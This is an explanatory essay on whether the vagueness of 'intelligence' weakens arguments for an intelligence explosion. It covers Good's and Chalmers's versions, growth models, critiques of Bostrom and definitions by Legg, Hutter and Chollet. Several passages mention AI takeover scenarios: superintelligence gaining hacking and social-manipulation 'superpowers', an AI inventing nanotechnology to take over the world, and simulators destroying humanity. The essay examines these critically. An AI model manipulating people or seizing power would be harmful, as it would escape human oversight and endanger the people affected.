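# Does the vagueness of "intelligence" undermine arguments for an intelligence explosion?

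## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the work "intelligence" does in it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) rapidly becomes far more capable than humans because each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The idea dates from the 1960s. For decades, people discussed it mostly on internet forums and in popular books, and few academics took it up. AI companies and governments now have a practical reason to discuss it, since AI systems already do part of the research that leads to new ones.

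*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, cites the AI company Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI argues that only thousands of people work on frontier research, while copies of a capable AI system could add the equivalent of millions more, and years of progress might then happen in months. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act on this possibility.

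Critics reply that "intelligence" is too ill-defined to explode. To judge that reply, we need to know where the argument uses the word and what the word has to mean in each place.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built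 in the twentieth century.

The argument, leaving aside the forecast, takes up one paragraph of a long paper, and later writers have had to fill in the steps. Much of the paper is a theory of how assemblies of brain cells might represent meaning. The blogger jefftk (2026) reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* having only seen people cite the paper for that one paragraph.

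The argument needs another step to show that a machine "better" than anything people can design is also better than the ultraintelligent machine that designs it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies this step in *The Singularity*. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it lies within the range of what people can design. A machine that designs better than any person can go beyond that range, and so can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

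But Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out economic models that show how the explosion could fail to follow. Each improvement might take more research effort than the last (diminishing returns), or some step that nobody can speed up might hold back the whole process (a bottleneck).

### Chalmers's version

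Chalmers rewrote the argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is false. He starts with three definitions. "AI", in his special sense, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

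1. There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters). This is the equivalence premise.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters). This is the extension premise.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters). This is the amplification premise.
4. So there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these periods to be cautious; many advocates of the idea expected much shorter ones. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

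He offers two main arguments for the equivalence premise. First, if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. Second, evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it too, and faster. One can resist both arguments, for instance by holding that the brain does something no machine could copy, or that evolution needed an extraordinary amount of luck.

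The extension premise depends on how people get to AI. An *extendible method* is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making intelligent beings at present, is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has the same limit, since past a certain point a more faithful copy of a human brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, because a researcher who has reached the human level with a learning algorithm can go on to improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thinks that people will either reach AI by an extendible method or reach it by some other route that soon helps them find one. An opponent would have to say that humans are at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or that human ingenuity can create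 intelligence equal to its own but no greater.

The amplification premise restates Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. The unit of progress is the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If each system can create another that exceeds it by at least that gap, intelligence rises without end and the series eventually reaches AI++. The steps must add up to a large enough increase, and Chalmers ensures this by treating the gap as a ratio. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, and superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough. The assumption that each system can create such a successor rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this thesis as the most promising place to attack the argument.

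The phrase "absent defeaters" appears in every line, and Chalmers defines it narrowly. A *defeater* is something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that set technology back, a general unwillingness to build such machines, and a government that prevented the work by law or force. Resource shortages are a borderline case. If the designers are incapable of making the next improvement, that is not a defeater, and the premise is false. Without this restriction, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. The restriction makes the argument about what humans and their machines are able to do, and leaves open whether they will do it. Chalmers thinks that if anything stops an explosion, it will most likely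 be a lack of motivation or a contrary motivation.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The induction yields a series of better and better machines but doesn't establish how quickly they will arrive. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. How fast the machines improve, and whether that improvement counts as an explosion, depends on the kind of growth.

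Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard model. Let A be some measure of an AI system's cognitive capability, and let the speed at which A rises depend on how high it already is:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r determines the type of growth. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the speed of progress, and A grows linearly, by the same amount every year. If r is 1, the speed is proportional to A, and A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, the percentage rises with A. Growth is then hyperbolic, and A passes every finite level before some fixed date. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, and growth of this type is singular growth.

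To see how much the three types of growth differ, suppose a system starts with a score of 1 and takes two years to reach 2 under each. The table gives the year in which it reaches higher scores, with r set at 2 for the hyperbolic case.

| Score | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 4 | year 6 | year 4 | year 3 |
| 8 | year 14 | year 6 | year 3.5 |
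| 16 | year 30 | year 8 | year 3.75 |
| 1,024 | year 2,046 | year 20 | just before year 4 |

If a quantity first doubles in two years, its later doublings depend on the type of growth. Under linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes two years. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

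The hyperbolic column has the same timing as a model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Solomonoff imagined AI systems that make computers faster and run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computer speed lets the systems work twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. The two explosions together are much stronger than either alone. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, and the first takes two years. If the process could go on forever, intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. If every generation instead took two years, intelligence would rise by only 21% in that time.

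Ord shows that this holds generally. The generation time is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so singular growth is impossible however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because training a new model or building a new chip takes time.

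Hardly anybody expects a real system to reach infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, observe that friction in finite natural systems usually slows growth well before that point, bending the curve into an S. Nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research. A model with a mathematical singularity must stop fitting at some point, but it may fit well through a long period of growth before then.

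Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Good's argument doesn't require such extreme growth, and Chalmers's main use of "singularity" covers the process Good describes whether or not anything heads towards infinity. Progress could also be dangerously fast without following an unusual growth curve. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

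### Ranking, growth and consequences

Chalmers acknowledges that AI+ and AI++ do "not even make sense" unless there is such a thing as intelligence and systems can be compared by how much of it they have. He therefore assumes, for simplicity, a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, and later restates the argument without it. He also stipulates that intelligence here is a matter of behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether a machine could really understand anything or be conscious. It remains uncertain which tasks a more intelligent system would perform better, and by how much.

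In the argument as Good and Chalmers first state it, the word has three separate jobs.

The argument uses "intelligence" to rank systems. AI+ is by definition more intelligent than any human, and every machine in the series has to be more intelligent than its maker. Good's definition makes this ranking look easier than it is, because a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity is more intelligent however the activities are weighted. Later machines may not beat their predecessors at everything. If a new machine is better than its predecessor at programming but worse at planning experiments, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts before calling the new machine more intelligent.

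The argument also treats intelligence as a quantity that grows, which requires more than a ranking. Ord points out that people could agree on the order of all AI systems and still have no idea what numbers to give them. But "10% more intelligent" requires numbers, and "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" requires at least a way to compare distances. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), an early defence of Good, admits that no measure of general intelligence is precise, objective and extensible beyond humans. It holds that the common-sense notion is enough, because "intelligence explosion" is a qualitative idea, yet it describes the explosion as a rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level. The growing quantity must also be what makes a machine better at designing machines. Intelligence in the ordinary sense does not guarantee that ability, since many very intelligent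 people would be no use in an AI laboratory.

Finally, the word "intelligence" connects the growth to things people care about. Chalmers says that an explosion matters because of particular capacities that might explode with it, such as the capacities to do science, make weapons and take over the world. Loosemore ties the scale to discovery, so that an artificial scientist at 1,000 times the human level could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. This makes the link to science true by definition, but the link to winning a war or running a country still needs a separate argument.

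The argument uses "intelligence" to rank systems, to measure their growth, and to link that growth to its consequences, and it is easy to slide from one use to another without noticing. Suppose AI systems get rapidly better at writing the code that trains their successors. Their ability at this task is growing, and each improvement helps produce the next. It doesn't follow that those systems outrank people overall, or that they could cure a disease or overthrow a government. A critic who shows that intelligence is not one well-defined property may have found a fault in all three uses, or in only one. The force of the objection therefore depends on which uses, if any, require such a property.

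## The objection that intelligence is ill-defined

Critics who call intelligence ill-defined make at least four complaints. Some say there is no single property to rank or measure, only many abilities. Some accept the concept for humans but doubt that it extends to machines. Others object that the word changes meaning between premises. Still others say it explains nothing and only stands in for unspecified powers. These complaints challenge different parts of the argument, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

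### Vagueness and multiplicity

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from everyone else, but height is still a well-defined quantity, and the claim that children grow taller is clear. Multiplicity is a different problem, in which one word covers several properties. A marathon runner and a weightlifter are both fit, but we can't say which is fitter without specifying the activity.

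The vagueness of "intelligence" does little harm to Chalmers's argument. People might disagree for years about which machine was the first AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans), but his conclusion is about AI++, which is so far above the human level that the exact point where AI+ begins hardly matters. The possibility that intelligence is several different abilities is a more serious problem, because there may then be no single scale for measuring how far a machine is above humans.

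Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives a simple example of how "intelligent" can have more than one meaning. In discussions of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its typed conversation from a human's, the word means roughly having thought or reason. It means something else when we call one person more intelligent than another, because both people think. Chalmers avoids this confusion by treating intelligence as a matter of behaviour alone, but that leaves open which behaviour counts.

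A more precise definition of intelligence does not by itself solve the problem. In a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord ranks systems by computational class, roughly the kinds of problem a system could solve with unlimited time and memory. He argues that no system can create another in a higher class, so AI++ is out of reach. His definition is exact, and if he is right, Chalmers's argument fails under it. But Chalmers replied in 2012 that a single class can include everything from mice to Einstein. The limit Bringsjord describes therefore has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a difference in intelligence.

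### Many abilities and no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the "linear model" of intelligence, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Much writing about AI assumes such a line. In *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes machines that start far below the human level, match an individual human, then match humanity as a whole, and keep rising.

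Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far above the human level in some areas and below it in others, and to make surprising errors even where it excels. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots such as ChatGPT "savant systems" because they outdo people at some tasks and do badly at others that most adults find easy.

Researchers can make an image classifier, a program that labels the objects in pictures, give the wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that no person notices. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people cannot see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that the programs had never grasped the categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack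 general intelligence. On their account, a single absurd mistake shows only that a machine has a blind spot, though it might show that the machine was far below us if intelligence lay along one line.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's first argument against placing intelligence on a single line is that any overall score depends on how much each kind of task counts. They argue that for any scoring model, another about as plausible would produce a very different score. Suppose one system scores 90 at programming and 40 at planning experiments, while a second scores 60 at both. If the two skills count equally, the first system wins by 65 to 60. If planning counts double, the second wins by 60 to about 57. Chilson and Schwitzgebel classify this problem as vagueness, but it is multiplicity, because the ranking depends on the weights even though the scores in the example are exact.

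If a single property explained performance on every task, researchers could try to measure it directly and wouldn't need to choose weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a property exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room, grasping things and following speech all take extremely complex processing, but it is far from clear that these abilities reflect the same property as solving verbal puzzles. If we leave them out, "general" intelligence omits a large part of what human minds do. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others (the general factor, or *g*), but a correlation within one species need not hold in machines. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes them as generally capable as humans.

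They keep the word "intelligence" for the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Humans do well in only a small part of that range. We could carry out almost none of our plans in the deep sea, for example, and we are much worse than dolphins at echolocation.

This version of the objection is strongest against claims about growth. Plotting intelligence over time requires measuring it on a single scale, and without a linear ordering, Chilson and Schwitzgebel write, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". Chalmers's assumption that each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker would be meaningless until someone chose how to weight different abilities, and different weights could give a different percentage. A critic who wanted to show that AI was improving slowly would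 still need evidence about the abilities themselves.

A machine like Good's, which beats every person at everything, can still be ranked above humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is much less likely than one that is better than humans at some things and worse at others, because a system built so differently from a brain will probably still have weaknesses where humans are strong. That inference is shaky, because a different design is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but the machine could still be better than humans at everything. Two chess programs, for example, can have quite different strengths and both beat every human player.

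The critics' case is stronger against claims about the consequences of an intelligence explosion. If abilities can vary as independently as they suppose, excellence at one kind of task is poor evidence of ability at another. The claim that a machine brilliant at AI research could also outwit a government would then need separate support.

### A human concept applied to machines

Even if intelligence were one property in humans, machines might not have it, or people might have no fair way to compare machines with humans. Several contributors to the symposium raised similar doubts.

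The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what they want to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a similar worry about the phrase "human-level". Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and humans read slowly and can hold very little in working memory. The standard also changes. Mastery of chess was considered a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it.

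Chalmers replies to Dennett that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion by that measure would still matter enormously. This reply supports the importance of an explosion but does not make one more likely. Such a measure might give much weight to conversation and tact, and it is unclear why gains in those should make a machine proportionately better at designing machines. Dennett's objection therefore weakens the ranking of machines against people and leaves the proportionality thesis in need of support, but does not show that either is false.

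The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a body and on constant interaction with the world, so a machine thinking in isolation could not become superintelligent. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies. On this view, a contest between one machine and one person compares two parts of larger systems. An engineer, for example, could design very little without colleagues, instruments and libraries. Heylighen also suggested that an explosion could slow down and level off for lack of values, which need a rich environment.

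The psychiatrist Chris Nunn similarly feared that AI would leave out culture, and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that it would leave out understanding, each of which they saw as crucial to human intelligence. If they are right, the equivalence premise is false of any machine that lacks these things, but it could still be true of other machines. Chalmers replies that engineers can build in whatever human intelligence requires. An AI could have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, or engineers could simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain.

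Chalmers concedes that this may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. A system that has to learn by acting in the physical world, or by taking part in a culture, may also need a long time for each generation, unless its surroundings are simulated and sped up too. His reply therefore defends the possibility of human-level AI better than the speed of an explosion.

Chalmers adds that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with information-processing. He says the argument also works with "understanding" in place of intelligence, because systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with greater understanding still. Another part of his reply gives a reason to doubt this. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher remarked that Good's reasoning might apply to teaching. Chalmers worked out the parallel: training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher"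 could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. He is doubtful, partly because a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The same doubt applies to understanding and any other substitute for intelligence, because the argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold for the new property, and changing the definition cannot guarantee that it does.

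Nunn went further and questioned whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, as did the philosopher Jesse Prinz in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*. If it is not, calling a machine "more intelligent than any human" means nothing, and the argument fails the first time it compares a machine's intelligence with ours. Prinz's other main objection takes superintelligence for granted, and neither it nor Chalmers's reply depends on how intelligence is defined. Prinz says that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". It proves too much because, by the same reasoning, the singularity has probably happened already and we are living in a simulation that superintelligent beings created. Those beings, Prinz suggests, would probably destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers answers that they would probably leave most of their simulations unobserved and find ways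 to keep them from becoming dangerous.

### Changes of meaning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

An argument can fail if its premises are true only in different senses of "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the first of five linked posts from 2018, makes this objection to Bostrom and identifies three meanings of the word in his book. On page 22, intelligence is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. On pages 70 and 76, it is a measurable quantity along a single dimension, a sort of general mental effectiveness. On page 107, it is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

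According to the critique, Bostrom's case for an explosion switches between the first two meanings. He uses the broad meaning from page 22 when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than humans at improving AI, because improving AI is one of the things that human minds do. He then treats intelligence as one quantity whose growth depends on its present level. On pages 75–76 he puts it into a differential equation, much as Ord does with capability, and this requires intelligence to be a single number.

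According to the critique, the argument for an intelligence explosion has a problem whether intelligence is a mixture of abilities or a single quantity. If it is a mixture, there is no one variable to put into the equation, and many separate skills might have to improve in the right balance before a machine became better at designing AI. The equation makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity, rather like IQ, but a machine could then have a lot of it and still be useless at building better AI.

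Bostrom uses the third meaning when he describes what a superintelligence would do. He expects it to gain six "cognitive superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. The critique argues that this is reasonable if the machine already exceeds essentially all human abilities, but that there is no reason to expect skill at prediction and planning alone to bring the rest. Yet it also argues that Bostrom must mean only that narrow skill when he claims that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, even filling the universe with paperclips, because a machine with every human ability would also be good at moral reflection and might well drop such a goal.

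The critique rates how plausible each outcome would be under each meaning, and admits that the ratings are vague and subjective.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Rapid growth in intelligence | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all human cognitive abilities | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| One measurable quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
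| Prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

No meaning of "intelligence" makes every outcome likely. The meaning that makes rapid growth likely makes the superpowers highly unlikely, and the reverse is true of the broad meaning. This conflict is the damaging one because it separates the growth of intelligence from its consequences. The columns about goals matter less here, since someone could accept an intelligence explosion and reject Bostrom's view of the machines' goals.

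If the charge is right, Bostrom's conclusion is unsupported. It could still be true, and a further premise might repair the argument by connecting the different meanings of "intelligence", such as the claim that a machine's many abilities rise together.

The critique overstates its case against rapid growth. Its text says that there is no reason to think a mixture of abilities could grow in a self-reinforcing way, but its table makes the much stronger claim that such growth is "highly unlikely". Self-reinforcing growth also doesn't need a single variable. Ecologists model predators and prey with two linked equations, one for each population, and the size of each population affects the growth of the other. A commenter on the post made a similar point, calling the single quantity "a red herring" because an AI could make progress on several variables at once.

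### "Intelligence" as an empty explanation

*The Futility of Intelligence*, by a blogger who writes as XiXiDu, objects to using the word "intelligence" as an explanation by itself. XiXiDu does not object to saying that a machine computes a particular algorithm, because others can examine the details. But saying that an AI would have an advantage because of its "intelligence" adds no predictions about what the AI would do.

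XiXiDu proposes two tests of whether the word "intelligence" adds anything to a claim. The first is to delete it. Take the claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. Without "superhuman intelligence", the claim is that the AI will invent nanotechnology and take over the world, and XiXiDu thinks nothing is lost. The second test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic" and ask whether the new sentence conveys any less.

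The deletion test is too strict. One commenter compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast rules out other reasons, such as a head start or rivals who are not trying. Deleting "because it is fast" leaves the prediction unchanged but removes the explanation. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons.

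Someone can time the cheetah before the race, though, whereas intelligence often can't be measured in advance. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell a brilliant general from a lucky one. Among ordinary generals who each fight four evenly matched battles, about one in sixteen will win all four by chance. Suppose that one general in a hundred is gifted enough to win such battles every time. Then a general who wins all four has only about a 14% chance of being gifted. If the victories are the only evidence of the general's intelligence, calling the general intelligent adds little to the record of victories. Intelligence explains more when there is separate evidence for it, such as the general's performance at other tasks.

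A commenter also argued that some general ability must exist, because a dog would be terrible at commanding an army, even if someone read it Clausewitz's *On War*, and just as bad at chess and mathematics. This is good evidence that something broad separates people from dogs, but weaker evidence that gains above the human level would bring similar advantages in every field.

XiXiDu's complaint also applies to the growth step, since one of the examples is an AI that uses superior intelligence to acquire vastly superhuman capabilities within weeks. But it most weakens the inference from growth to consequences. Someone who says that a machine would be intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology has not said what experiments it would need, who would run them or how long they would take. The prediction may still be true, but it is unsupported until someone says which abilities the machine would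 use and why it would have them.

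## Replies that keep the concept of intelligence

Some of those who want to keep "intelligence" in the argument define it precisely enough to measure. Others say that it is no vaguer than most useful words, and that the argument doesn't require more precision.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The most ambitious definition comes from the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and distilled their common features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence in much the same way. But Legg and Hutter also express intelligence as a single number, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nobody can do this without making arbitrary choices.

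In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent acts repeatedly, and each time its environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

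An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is then a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward on offer is never more than 1.
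- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

Legg and Hutter cannot weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. IQ tests also favour simple patterns. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter's weighting likewise rewards agents that expect simple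 patterns.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess superbly but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best of them would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter consider this the right result for a measure of general intelligence.

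One weakness of the measure is that it can't be computed, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence has none. If they had defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This defends the concept well, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker.

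The weights are a more serious problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even people who accept that appeal must choose a programming language (formally, a reference machine), because the length of the shortest program depends on the language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters each length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, so the ranking of two agents with similar scores could easily reverse.

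The measure also gives hardly any weight to AI research, which is a more basic difficulty for the explosion argument. An AI laboratory, with its code, hardware and staff, would presumably take an extremely long program to describe, so a system could become far better at designing AI with almost no change in its score. Legg and Hutter also admit that humans might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from our senses. Their measure avoids Dennett's complaint that any scale people devise will be centred on humans, but it also allows a machine to count as AI+, more intelligent than any human, without being able to design better AI, which is the ability the argument depends on.

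### Definitions based on efficiency

Legg and Hutter's measure does not account for how much computing power an agent uses. An agent that needs a warehouse of computers gets the same score as one that earns the same rewards on a laptop. Other definitions make efficiency part of intelligence.

In their 2012 defence of the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon define intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is a system's ability to bring about outcomes it prefers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested measuring it by ranking all possible outcomes according to the system's preferences and finding what share rank at least as high as the one the system achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 ranks that high, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10.

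If intelligence is optimization power divided by resources, an AI system that gets ten times as much computing power and doubles its optimization power becomes only a fifth as intelligent. But it is now better at achieving its goals, which may include building a better successor. An explosion that came mainly from adding hardware might therefore not count as an intelligence explosion.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as a different kind of efficiency. He calls it skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns to do things that nobody prepared it for. On this view, skill is the product of intelligence, but a system can also be very skilled because its developers built the skill in or gave it an enormous amount of practice. Chollet's measure therefore takes account of the range of tasks, how far they differ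 from anything the system has met, what knowledge it started with and how much experience it needed. A system does well if it becomes good at unfamiliar tasks with little prior knowledge and little practice.

Chollet's ARC tests apply this idea with puzzles that people find easy and that a machine cannot solve from memory. Some systems beat the first version by using much more computing power, so the second version made that harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a third version, which places a system in an environment it has never seen and counts the moves the system takes to solve it. A system beats the test if, on average, it needs no more moves than people do. The count is meant to stand for several quantities at once, including the data, time and computing power used and the risk taken, a choice the paper calls "opinionated".

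*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is more sympathetic to Chollet but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. Somebody who learned slowly and then made great discoveries for forty years would be a difficult case for Chollet's definition.

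### How the definitions disagree

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, play the same set of games. A's developers gave it a million practice games, while B's gave it a thousand. A earns 90% of the available reward and B earns 60%. Only one possible outcome in 1,024 is as good as A's, and one in 16 is as good as B's, so A exerts 10 bits of optimization power and B exerts 4. A uses ten units of computing power and B uses one. The table compares them on simplified versions of the three measures, with every game weighted equally.

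| Measure | A | B | More intelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence: average reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Optimization power per unit of computing | 1 bit | 4 bits | B |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency: reward per thousand practice games | 0.0009 | 0.6 | B |

A is more intelligent by the first measure and B by the other two. The two efficiency measures can also disagree. If B needed 100 units of computing power instead of one, it would exert only 0.04 bits per unit, less than A, but it would still have learned far more from each practice game.

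Real systems differ as much as these invented ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on Chollet's tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Whether such systems count as about equally intelligent depends on whether intelligence is measured by accuracy or by efficiency.

The definitions can conflict and still all be coherent. A company that wanted the best possible player would choose A, and one with little training data might choose B. But because the definitions conflict, "AI is becoming more intelligent" can be true by one respectable definition and false by another. The proportionality thesis needs separate support whichever definition someone chooses.

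### Hutter on whether intelligence can explode

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) applied the universal measure he had published with Legg five years earlier to the intelligence explosion. He agrees with most of Chalmers's paper but says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. Hutter thinks that without one we cannot tell what an explosion would be, or whether anyone would notice it.

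He imagines a society of software people who live in a simulated world, on computers that keep getting faster. The effect depends on how the society uses the extra computing power:

- If everything in the simulation speeds up equally, its inhabitants notice no change in themselves. The outside world just seems to slow down. Humans watching from outside see the society move faster and faster until they can no longer follow it, and in the end it may look to them like random noise.
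- If the power goes into adding more people, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that this would continue as the population grew.
- If the people speed up and their surroundings do not, they have longer to think before each decision. Their decisions should improve, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with the same information.

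Computing power explodes in all three cases, but Hutter sees no clear explosion of intelligence in the first two. He asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same answers. He doesn't settle the question, and concedes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. The answer may matter less to the humans outside than Hutter's discussion suggests, since much faster research could transform their lives either way.

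The universal measure also has a maximum, which is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Hutter says that a maximum seems at first to make an intelligence explosion impossible, and he uses games as examples. In tic-tac-toe, a player with a perfect strategy cannot improve, however fast its computer is. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take so much computing power that programs can keep getting better without ever reaching it. The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter leaves open whether intelligence in it has any limit.

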